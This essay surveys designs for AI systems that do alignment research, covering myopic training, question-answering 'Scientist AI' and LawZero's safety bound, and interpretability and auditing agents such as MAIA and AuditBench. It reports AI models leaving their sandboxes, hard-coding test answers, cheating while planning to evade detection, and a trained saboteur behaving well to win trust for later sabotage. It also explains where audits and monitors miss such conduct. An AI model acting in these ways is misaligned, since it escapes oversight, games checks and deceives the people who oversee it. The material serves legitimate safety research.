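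This is a company's account of its own model, and it gives no figures for how often the failures occurred. The model was probably also more capable than its predecessors in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of persistence. Even so, the contest is close to the work an alignment research agent would do, and the same persistence that made the model useful also led it to leave the sandbox.

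OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This complicates the case for leaving a model weak at long tasks, because a model with poor memory and strong persistence could forget its restrictions and keep working. A developer who leaves memory weak should therefore also end each session before the model forgets its instructions, even though capping task length reduces output.

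### Long projects and open-ended goals

Some alignment research doesn't fit easily into short sessions. An agent testing a new theory may need to pursue an unpromising idea for days before it learns whether the idea works, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed partly because they gave up on such ideas too early. Short-lived workers would probably make this problem worse, because each would have to decide from a note whether to continue another worker's failing experiment.

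In their Redwood Research post, Greenblatt and Stastny say that short-sightedness within a task helps little when the main task is as open-ended as working out how humans can keep control of the future and then doing it. The problem is the goal as well as the length of the work, because the task is to produce distant effects and a system can't do that without planning for them. Greenblatt and Stastny also doubt that developers could get competitive results by relying purely on feedback about the process, as MONA does, and suggest that a hybrid which also uses outcomes might lose less performance.

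They partly defend systems built from myopic parts. Combining many such models in a larger system could help, and they find it plausible that a huge system of this kind would be the better way to pursue open-ended projects, even with almost no human intervention. Such a system could reduce some worries about misalignment, but it might be much less efficient, and it could fail the way a bureaucracy does when its employees are short-sighted. The mistaken interpretability study is a small example of this, since no worker tried to mislead anyone.

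The objection is weaker for a supervised assistant than for a full handover. If humans choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers, they keep the open-ended part of the work. A developer could go further and build a system that only answers questions.

### When short-sighted parts make a far-sighted whole

A system can pursue a distant goal even if none of its workers does. The program that assigns the tasks may follow a long plan, and notes can carry that plan from one worker to the next. The developer may also accidentally reintroduce long-term incentives by keeping the prompts and scaffolds that led to successful projects, or by training the next model on transcripts of those projects. Both practices select for whatever produced success, including hacks that nobody noticed. To keep the training myopic, the developer would have to choose prompts, scaffolds and transcripts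 without using the projects' final results, and so ignore some of the most useful evidence.

Long-range behaviour can also survive in a single model. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that a model will avoid them. A model that has developed a character of its own may pursue some hacks that training never rewarded. A model that was scheming before myopic training might therefore keep its aims.

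Developers can compromise by training on immediate rewards for the next few steps and on approval for everything after that. In the grid environment, lengthening this horizon helped the agent when the overseer's approval was inaccurate, but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that any particular horizon rules out longer hacks. An agent may take the first step of a long hack because it happens to pay off soon, and then need to look only a little way ahead to finish the hack.

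### Approving only what the overseer understands

Models trained with MONA miss out on good strategies that an overseer can't recognise, which is a deliberate trade-off. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in its match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. An overseer rating each move would probably have discouraged it. AlphaGo could learn such moves safely because the rules of Go define winning exactly, whereas alignment research has no comparable measure of success.

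The overseer can also approve the wrong things. Filan raised an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020. To rate a step, an overseer has to imagine where it leads, so a model can learn to produce steps that the overseer imagines will lead somewhere good. If a model is writing a book, the overseer might approve the first paragraph because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that it will turn out to be propaganda for AI. The model would then have learned a long-term plan from a myopic reward. Asking better-informed people to predict the outcome doesn't fully solve this. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score without saying why.

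These limits hinder some kinds of research more than others. In scored experiments, the agents' best methods were often conventional, so an overseer would have understood most of them. Interpretability workers can justify a step by saying what they expect to see when they alter a component. In conceptual work, an overseer may have no good way to tell a valuable but strange idea from a persuasive mistake. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as they can still evaluate accurately, which for conceptual work may be only a few paragraphs of argument.

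## Building research systems that answer questions but do not act

A model trained with MONA still takes actions, even though an overseer approves each one. A tool-like system only answers questions or makes predictions, and people or a separate program decide what to do with the output.

The sycophancy study from the last section is useful for comparing designs of this kind. A team wants to know why a model agrees with users who are confidently wrong. The team has found a component that may react to the user's confidence or only to the length of the question.

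### Tools, services and specialised models

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but doesn't seek to maximise anything. Under his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve a given aim. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives.

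If researchers asked a tool that only answers questions how to reduce sycophancy in a model, it might suggest training the model on balanced examples or training it to contradict every user. The researchers would reject the second plan, but an agent that rated it higher would have carried it out. This protection depends on people recognising a bad plan, which is easy here but much harder when the plan is a long training procedure with side effects that nobody understands.

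In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler criticises researchers for picturing advanced AI as a single mind with a goal, an idea they took from idealised models of human decisions. He proposes many separate AI services, each built for a limited task. In a study, one might search the literature for rival explanations, another might write question pairs of equal length, and a third might run the test. Each service can act within its task, but none has to pursue the aim of the whole study. As with short-lived workers, however, whatever coordinates the services may follow a long plan.

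In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. One was to train a model only on science, mathematics and engineering, so that it would learn little about people and should be less able to deceive them. Such a model could analyse the component's activity as a mathematical pattern, but it couldn't recognise when a user sounds confident, so the team would have to label the questions. This design suits formal proof much better than auditing.

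Hubinger also discussed microscope AI, in which researchers study what a model has learned instead of asking it for advice. For example, researchers could train a network to predict when another model will agree with a user, then look inside the network to see which features of the conversation it relies on. The method is limited by the tools for interpreting networks, which may include small models that explain network activity.

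### Scientist AI

A more recent design keeps broad knowledge, including knowledge of people, and tries to remove goals instead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. It has two parts:

- The world model proposes theories that could explain the data. Each theory describes causes and effects in ordinary or formal language.
- The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

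Both parts follow Bayesian statistics, which spreads belief over every plausible theory. Shorter theories start with more belief, and theories that fit the data gain more:

belief in a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data under that theory

probability of an answer = sum over theories of (belief in the theory × probability of the answer under it)

Suppose the theory that the component reacts to length takes 10 bits to write down, and the theory that it reacts to confidence takes 12. The length theory then starts out four times as likely. The data so far have a probability of 0.3 under the length theory and 0.6 under the confidence theory, so the length theory now has a probability of 2/3 and the confidence theory 1/3.

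The team is thinking of repeating the test with questions of equal length. If the component reacts to confidence, it has a 90% chance of still telling the pairs apart. If it reacts to length, the chance is 10%. The inference machine would calculate the overall probability as (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.1), or about 37%. A system that chose the theory with the best fit to the data would pick the confidence theory and answer 90%.

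The same calculation can help choose experiments. If the component still distinguishes the pairs, belief in the confidence theory rises from 33% to 82%, and if it doesn't, belief falls to 5%. Switching the component off would be less informative if both theories predict the same result. Ranking experiments by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty requires only probabilities, so people can run the experiments and the system doesn't need a preference about the outcome.

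Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goal-directedness, meaning that it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developer gives twice as much weight to one class as to another. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, can affect the world only through its answers, and is meant to have no goals for several reasons:

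- Training fits the system to a fixed set of data, so the effects of its answers never change its score.
- Each consistent question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting beliefs. A perfectly trained system therefore has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

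The second reason holds exactly only if training is perfect, and a real network will only approximate the perfectly trained one. It also fails for questions that contradict the data, because these have no correct probability, so any answer fits.

An ordinary language model learns to write what a person would have written. Scientist AI would instead record each sentence as "this author wrote X" and infer whether X is true. If it read in an old paper that a component detects confidence, it would account for the chance that the author was mistaken.

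Limiting a system to answering questions does not remove its hazardous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons, and propose using a second copy of the system to block dangerous answers. Scientist AI is a strong reasoner with little agency of its own, so a developer worried about misuse would still need to filter the training data or control access.

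The design was also far from ready in 2025. Researchers had tested the proposed inference methods only on specialised problems with short theories. Bengio and colleagues therefore planned first to fine-tune an existing leading model as a safety check on other AI systems, and later to train a Scientist AI from scratch.

### What LawZero has proved

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this work, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. The project's main result so far is a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls the trained system the Predictor. A scaffold sends it questions and carries out any actions, and a guardrail withholds answers when the Predictor's estimate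 of their risk is too high.

The proof concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit despite the guardrail. It sorts possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss and uses two quantities. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. Then:

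probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The proof is a few lines of algebra that average over the bands, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 risky turns each, with the guardrail wrongly approving every turn. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, a single flaw could produce thousands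 of related mistakes, which would make the true fraction far larger.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if they shared some other property that it rewards. The paper describes the chance of a dangerous result as extremely small under the stated conditions, but says that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. It also specifies what the method for separating claims from facts must achieve but does not supply it, and leaves empirical validation to future work.

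The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or harms that could easily follow from one wrong answer. An alignment team would need protection against both. If the team asks whether a new model is safe to deploy and acts on the answer, a single mistake may be enough to cause harm.

Small risks can also add up. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each answer adds 0.05, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. Every answer passes, but if the effects accumulate, 100 answers multiply the odds by e^5, or about 148. A long research project could require hundreds of answers. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest giving the whole project a risk budget, but they haven't worked out how to do so.

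### How a system that answers questions becomes an agent

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that tools will lose out to agents. An agent is faster and more valuable to its owner because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each action. It can also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. In the sycophancy study, an agent could immediately test the hypothesis that question length mattered, while a tool would have to report the hypothesis and wait.

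Scientist AI partly addresses the point about experiments, since a program can rank them by how much information they should provide. But a person or a program still has to think of the experiments and decide when to give up on an idea. Kirgis and colleagues' agents struggled with this kind of judgement. A Predictor might need practice on real projects to do better, and rewarding it for how those projects turned out would bring back the incentive that LawZero wants to avoid.

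Another argument is that even an agent gets most of its ability from learning to predict static data, and that a comparatively thin layer of training and software turns the predictor into an agent. If so, a developer could keep the model as a predictor and write the outer layer as a program that people can inspect. But a research system that had never practised long projects might be too unreliable to finish them.

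A tool can become an agent without further training. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent with a certain goal would do next, takes that action, and includes the result in the next question. The combined system pursues the goal even if every answer is an honest prediction. This works even though Scientist AI has no memory between questions, because the program keeps the record.

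The tool's own advice might also lead a team to let it act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks for the best plan within their resources, the AI system is one of those resources. The best way to finish the sycophancy study may well be to let the system choose and run the next 500 tests. The tool could recommend this simply because it is the correct answer, and a team short of time might agree.

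LawZero accepts that useful systems will need some agency and wants to put that agency in the scaffold, where people can read the goal and the rules. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. An explicit goal in a program is easier to check than one hidden in a network's weights. But LawZero's proof does not cover scaffolds that act as agents, and a scaffold good enough to plan research might need a trained model.

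Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. Suppose a team asks how likely a line of research is to succeed. An answer of 10% might discourage people and cause the research to fail, while an answer of 80% might attract enough effort to make it succeed. Either prediction would prove accurate, so a system with a hidden preference could choose the answer that leads to the outcome it prefers.

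In LawZero's design, the Predictor works out what would follow from releasing each possible answer, and the scaffold chooses among the answers using written rules. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that the problem of several self-consistent answers therefore arises in the scaffold, not the Predictor. This makes the choice visible, but someone still has to decide which self-fulfilling answer a research team should be given.

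### Whether useful research requires dangerous reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a more basic objection, which applies to any attempt to build a system for harmless work only. They set it out in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the argument concerns an AI system that persuades politicians to ban dangerous AI, but they say that systems able to do alignment research fall into the same category. It has three premises:

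1. Work that would make a real difference requires powerful, general reasoning.
2. A system can apply the same reasoning to other problems, including how to escape control.
3. The system has goals of some kind and would achieve them better outside human control.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a system that only outputs mathematical proofs, which a trusted program checks. They ask what it could prove that would stop the next AI system from causing a catastrophe. "This system is safe" is not a mathematical statement, and anyone who could state it mathematically would already have solved most of the problem. They also compare the chess computer Deep Blue, which was narrow and had little economic effect, with ChatGPT, whose generality made it valuable.

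This is a strong argument against expecting a proof-only system to prevent a catastrophe by itself, but a weaker one against a supervised assistant that does part of the research while people choose the questions. Anthropic's agents reduced ten alignment failures with mostly conventional methods, so some useful research evidently doesn't need extraordinary reasoning. But people had already identified those failures, and that may have been the harder part.

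The second premise rests on an analogy to a system trained to drive red cars, which will also drive blue ones. A plan that depended on it failing to do so would be foolish. The evidence supports this for closely related skills, since Claude Mythos Preview reportedly became good at cyberattacks by practicing coding. Skills that are further apart transfer less reliably.

Someone building a science-only model has to reject this premise, at least when it comes to manipulating people, but someone building Scientist AI can accept it because that design needs general reasoning. Its Predictor can forecast a scheming model's next move only if it can work out what a schemer would do.

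The disagreement with LawZero is therefore over the third premise. In another part of the supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests. OpenAI's long-horizon model later also left its sandbox, to enter a contest.

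Both models had learned to complete tasks through reinforcement learning, the kind of training LawZero rules out. Their behavior shows that a system rewarded for results can pursue them in unwanted ways, but it is weaker evidence about a system rewarded only for explaining fixed data. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a further argument that accurate prediction alone produces goals.

One such argument is that text is full of people pursuing goals, so a model that learns to predict text also learns to imitate goal pursuit. Bengio and colleagues agree that this is a danger in ordinary language models, so they want to separate claims from facts. Another argument is that training might produce a planning process inside the network that uses accurate answers as a means to some other end. LawZero's 2026 paper does not rule this out, but it argues that such a process would either show up in the system's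 explanations or require a rare pattern of coordinated errors.

Separating prediction from goals is plausible but unproven. The argument that reasoning is general is a serious problem for designs that rely on limiting a model to a narrow subject, but it doesn't refute a design that keeps general reasoning and changes what training rewards.

### Evidence that a system has no goals

Good behaviour during testing is weak evidence that a system has no hidden goal, because a system with one may have a reason to answer accurately while people are testing it. It might also be able to tell when it is being trained. LawZero researchers found that language models can recognise some kinds of random noise added to their internal activity. Developers have used one kind, dropout, during training, so the researchers discuss whether it could reveal to a model that it is being trained.

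A better test is to look for a pattern in the errors. If a system has no preference between outcomes, its errors should be unrelated to the effects they have. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with the released prediction affecting the direction. To steer the number towards 10, a predictor would have to push it up when it is below 10 and down when it is above. A predictor that treats the two directions as mirror images around zero cannot do this, though it could still steer the number towards zero.

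An alignment team could try something similar. Suppose it asks a system whether various monitoring methods would catch a misbehaving model, using 200 cases where the team already knows the answer, and the system gets 40 wrong. If the errors are unrelated to their effects, about 20 of them should encourage developers to accept weaker monitoring. Chance alone would produce 32 or more such errors only about once in 11,000 tests.

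The system could also have picked up a bias from papers that overrate their own methods. To check, the team could present the same evidence as if it came from tests of factory sensors, where the answer doesn't affect how AI is controlled. A bias that appeared only in the monitoring questions would be more worrying than one that appeared in both versions. Even if the system passed both, it might still be honest only about questions whose answers people can check.

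Researchers can also train many copies and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. If they found many, this would show that LawZero's R, C or both are larger than hoped. A search that found none would prove little, because the dangerous copies might be rare or hard to recognise, and because R concerns random networks, which almost never have a loss as low as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics, but accept that such searches can only disprove a claim of safety, not certify one.

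An auditor can check the training record to see whether the objective used only fixed data and whether anything that happened after an answer was released influenced later updates. The auditor also has to check how the developer chose the final version, because a team that tries ten versions and keeps the one whose advice led to the best research results has selected for the consequences of its advice, even though no single training run rewarded them.

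A clean training record would rule out one known cause of goals, but not goals that arose by accident. LawZero wouldn't have even this evidence for the safety check it planned to build first, because it would fine-tune a leading model that had already learned to imitate people, and probably to please them.

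## Restricting a model to interpretability and auditing

A developer can restrict a system to one branch of alignment research, rather than trying to remove the system's goals as LawZero does. The usual candidate is interpretability, along with the auditing that draws on it.

Interpretability experiments can be very short. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a human expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron to describe what activates individual neurons (units of a network that each produce one number). Researchers can check many of the results, because a good description predicts which new texts will activate the neuron. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* adds a score based on intervening in the network. This work requires weapons knowledge only if the network under study has learned about weapons and someone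 has to recognise the relevant neurons.

A developer can put a general model in a narrow scaffold, train a small model for a single job, or pretrain a model on a restricted body of text.

### MAIA and its successors

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that explains neurons in image-recognition networks. MAIA placed a general model, OpenAI's image-reading GPT-4V, in a narrow scaffold. It could fetch the 15 images that most activated a neuron, generate or edit images to test an idea, and log the results. To limit confirmation bias, the team also let MAIA get image descriptions from a fresh copy of GPT-4V that had not seen the earlier experiments.

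The team tested MAIA's labels by using language models to choose image prompts that should activate a neuron if its label was right, and others that should not. It then generated the images and measured the neuron's response. MAIA's labels predicted these responses better than labels from MILAN, an older method that labels a fixed set of images without experimenting. MAIA's labels often did about as well as labels from human experts who used the same tools. On artificial neurons whose correct labels were known, human judges preferred MAIA's label to the expert's 53% of the time.

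In a more practical test, Rott Shaham and colleagues used a network that identified dog breeds partly by the background of the photograph. MAIA examined 50 neurons and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to the dogs themselves. Using only those neurons raised accuracy on dogs with unfamiliar backgrounds from 73.1% to 83.7%. A standard statistical method that also chose 22 neurons from the same data reached 75.7%.

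MAIA still needed supervision. It sometimes looked for evidence that confirmed its first idea, or drew conclusions from too few images, and its image editor sometimes removed the wrong object. Freely available models did much worse than GPT-4V in the same scaffold, so even this narrow job still needed a strong general model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported a similar pattern in 2023, with explanations improving as the model writing them became more capable.

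Later agents have kept much of MAIA's design. SAIA, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and write code freely, whereas MAIA had to fit each experiment into one fixed function. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives locally run models a shortened MAIA prompt and, after 25 rounds, a request for a conclusion. The prompt includes an instruction to use only the tools provided, but a model that writes Python can do much more than those tools allow, so the sandbox has to enforce the restriction.

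### One audit, step by step

Anthropic applied the same approach to auditing in July 2025. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigates a model with a hidden goal, one that writes evaluations, and one that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The conversational agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, and 88% of the evaluations measured what they were supposed to. The investigator did worse, succeeding in 10% to 13% of single investigations and 42% of the time when researchers pooled the findings of many, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*.

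*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained it not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool, and it finished by making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

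One target gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. The investigation went roughly as follows:

1. The agent used a tool that made the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.
2. The agent suspected that a user's employer affected the target's answers.
3. It tested this by presenting itself as users from different AI companies.
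4. The target favoured only the Anthropic users, so the agent narrowed its hypothesis to that company.

With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the team had trained the target, but it rarely did so using chat alone.

The table shows the agent's success rates across all 56 targets. The three most successful tools each used a helper model to write many varied prompts.

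| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Has the target continue plain text outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Sets the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | Summarises conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
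| Honesty steering | Pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the first three tools were no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Honesty steering did harm because it made targets report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The agent also misread good evidence. One target became peppier as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy. Another target cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. An interpretability tool picked up features related to competitive programming, yet the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than checking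 one.

Success also depended heavily on how the team had trained the targets. The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and a second round of training had penalised confessions. Across all tools, the agent's average success rate on these targets was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even that rate may overstate the agent's ability, since a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. Every target had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

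### An audit with innocent models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with these models and two harmless ones. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

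The automated auditor alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two and had almost always flagged it in the summaries of individual conversations. But that evidence was lost in the overall reports and average scores, because all five models also misbehaved in many unrelated ways. The human found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This suggests having a model run the conversations and a person read the worst of them. However, the saboteurs were easy cases, and a model trained to conceal its aims might not leave such obvious evidence.

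### Small models trained to describe neurons

Instead of restricting a general model, a developer can train a small one to do part of the job. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with eight billion weights:

1. For each neuron, they collected the pieces of text that activated it most.
2. GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller general models, wrote 50 possible descriptions.
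3. Another model used each description to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.
4. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best descriptions of 2,000 neurons, then used the result to describe all 458,752 neurons at a cost of about 4.6 cents each.
5. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 8,000 of these neurons.

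The small Llama model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini it had learned from. Choi and colleagues did not compare it with a leading general model. They did compare the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with a human expert, and its descriptions scored 0.61 on average against the expert's 0.55. The model's score came from the best of 25 attempts, while the expert made about three. The scoring model had also been trained on descriptions in a similar style. With a scoring model that lacked that training, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the gap narrowed.

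Neuron descriptions identify what activates a neuron, but not how the network uses it to reach a decision. Choi and colleagues also based theirs mainly on the texts that activated each neuron most, so a description may miss what the neuron does at lower levels of activity. Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of agents to split a broad explanation into separate meanings and refine each one against the neuron's activations.

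### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles from three open models, with 8, 9 and 70 billion weights, and from Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, the method adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

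new h = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

Here ‖·‖ means length, so the added activation has the same length as the oracle's own. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether the target is trying to hide something.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about a target's instructions, and in others it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it had to predict the words before or after the text that produced the activations. Training the 70-billion-weight oracle took only 90 hours of computing time on one advanced processor.

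The oracles were then tested on models with secrets, a kind of target they had never trained on. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of four auditing tasks. But they often guessed wrong, and they answered even when they had little basis for an answer.

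AuditBench measures how much oracles help a general model run an audit. On one target that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 14 of 16 with an oracle. But on the targets trained hardest against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with interpretability tools as a group than with chat alone.

It is also hard to tell what information an oracle's answer is based on. The oracle might reconstruct the target's original text from the activations and give an answer that any good reader of the text could give. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a serious obstacle to evaluation, and also finds flaws in the standard training data. The paper improves the data and the way the method inserts activations, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task.

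Anthropic has developed one alternative. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to put activations into words and another to rebuild the activations from those words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, May 2026). If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the words must have carried much of the information. Agents that could read these explanations did better than agents using other methods on a test of investigating a misaligned model. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations showed it thinking about how to avoid detection.

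### Pretraining on a restricted body of text

The most thorough restriction would be to pretrain a model only on the subjects needed for interpretability, such as programming, mathematics and research on neural networks. Hubinger's science-only proposal is similar. The closest existing models are the filtered ones described earlier, including those that Geodesic Research and Redwood Research pretrained without information useful for subverting oversight. The experiments on these models tested what they knew, so it is still unclear how well a model restricted to interpretability would do research.

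Training on a narrow range of text would be a particular problem for this job, because a model can only describe a neuron if it has learned the concept that activates it. Choi and colleagues' examples include neurons for reinforcement learning, for the east and west coasts of the United States, and for word fragments in more than one alphabet. A model that describes the neurons of a general system therefore needs to have learned nearly as broad a range of concepts as the system itself. A model trained without any text about pathogens would probably fail to describe neurons for pathogens, which are the ones a safety team would most want to find.

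Scoring each description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations could limit the damage. If the model lacks the right concept, its description would score low, and the low score would flag the neuron for a human specialist. The developer could count how many neurons need a specialist before deciding whether the restricted model saves any work.

### Restricted use and restricted ability

A narrow scaffold restricts what a model is used for but leaves its abilities intact. Without its scaffold, MAIA is GPT-4V, and Anthropic's auditing agents are Claude models with all of Claude's other abilities. One advantage is that a team can switch to a better model at any time, but each new model may also bring new dangerous abilities.

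A scaffold can prevent some harms, such as an agent browsing the web for exploits, but it does little to prevent sabotage within the permitted job. Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic uses Claude models to help assess the alignment of new ones. A disloyal auditor could stay within its scaffold and still leave a finding out of its report, as the automated auditor accidentally did for two of the saboteurs.

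Small trained models have limited abilities mainly because they are small. Transluce's neuron describer started as a general chat model, and its training to describe neurons was not designed to remove any of its knowledge. It is safer than a leading model because, with only eight billion weights, it is weak at most dangerous tasks. It also has little opportunity for sabotage, since it is given only 10 to 20 pieces of text at a time and is not told which neurons matter to an audit.

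Activation oracles fit this pattern less well. Karvonen and colleagues made each oracle by adding a small set of trained weights to a copy of the model under study. An oracle built this way for a leading model would contain the whole leading model, and removing the added weights would recover it. If the original model was scheming, its oracle might share its aims and give misleading answers, though the experiments did not test this.

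A developer could instead use a small model to read a large model's activations. Earlier work cited by Karvonen and colleagues found that models can explain another model's activations, but explain their own better. The developer would therefore lose some accuracy in exchange for a reader with fewer dangerous abilities. The amount lost depends on how much smaller the reader is. A useful experiment would train oracles of several sizes to read the same large model.

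### How much of the research small models can do

Trained readers can do a modest part of alignment research. They can do some interpretability work and gather evidence for an audit, but they can't design training experiments, choose what to prove, or judge a safety plan.

Even within interpretability, tools such as neuron describers handle only some of the steps. In the sycophancy study, a neuron describer could have helped worker C by suggesting that a neuron responded to confident questions. Testing that description on long but hesitant questions would have shown that the neuron also responded to length, but someone would first have had to suspect that length mattered and add those questions to the test. Similarly, the agents in AuditBench often had the evidence but failed to propose the right explanation.

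For now, a small reader is more like an instrument than a researcher, because a person or a more general model still has to decide what to use it on and interpret its answers. If a general model does this, the small reader can also act as a check on it. A team could keep the reader's original answers and compare a sample of them with the general model's final report, which would make it harder for the general model to leave something out unnoticed.

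### Whether explaining deception requires understanding it

One of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained shows why an auditor needs some understanding of deception. In a simulated scenario, an employee ordered the model to deploy another AI system without authorisation, and the model refused. In its private reasoning, it had noted that if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. An auditor that didn't know why someone would behave well to gain trust would have counted the refusal as good behaviour.

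Finding a secret may require less understanding than explaining it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered hidden words without being trained on a deceptive model. But they all started from models with ordinary pretraining, which includes a lot of text about lies and secrets, so their success doesn't show that a model without knowledge of deception could do the same.

A model can also understand deception without being able to carry it out. A small reader that answers one question at a time has little of the planning ability that sustained deception requires, even if it can recognise a lie. An auditing agent is a harder case because its job includes something close to manipulation. For example, the automated auditor invented the employee in the saboteur's scenario and had him claim emergency authority and threaten the model with termination.

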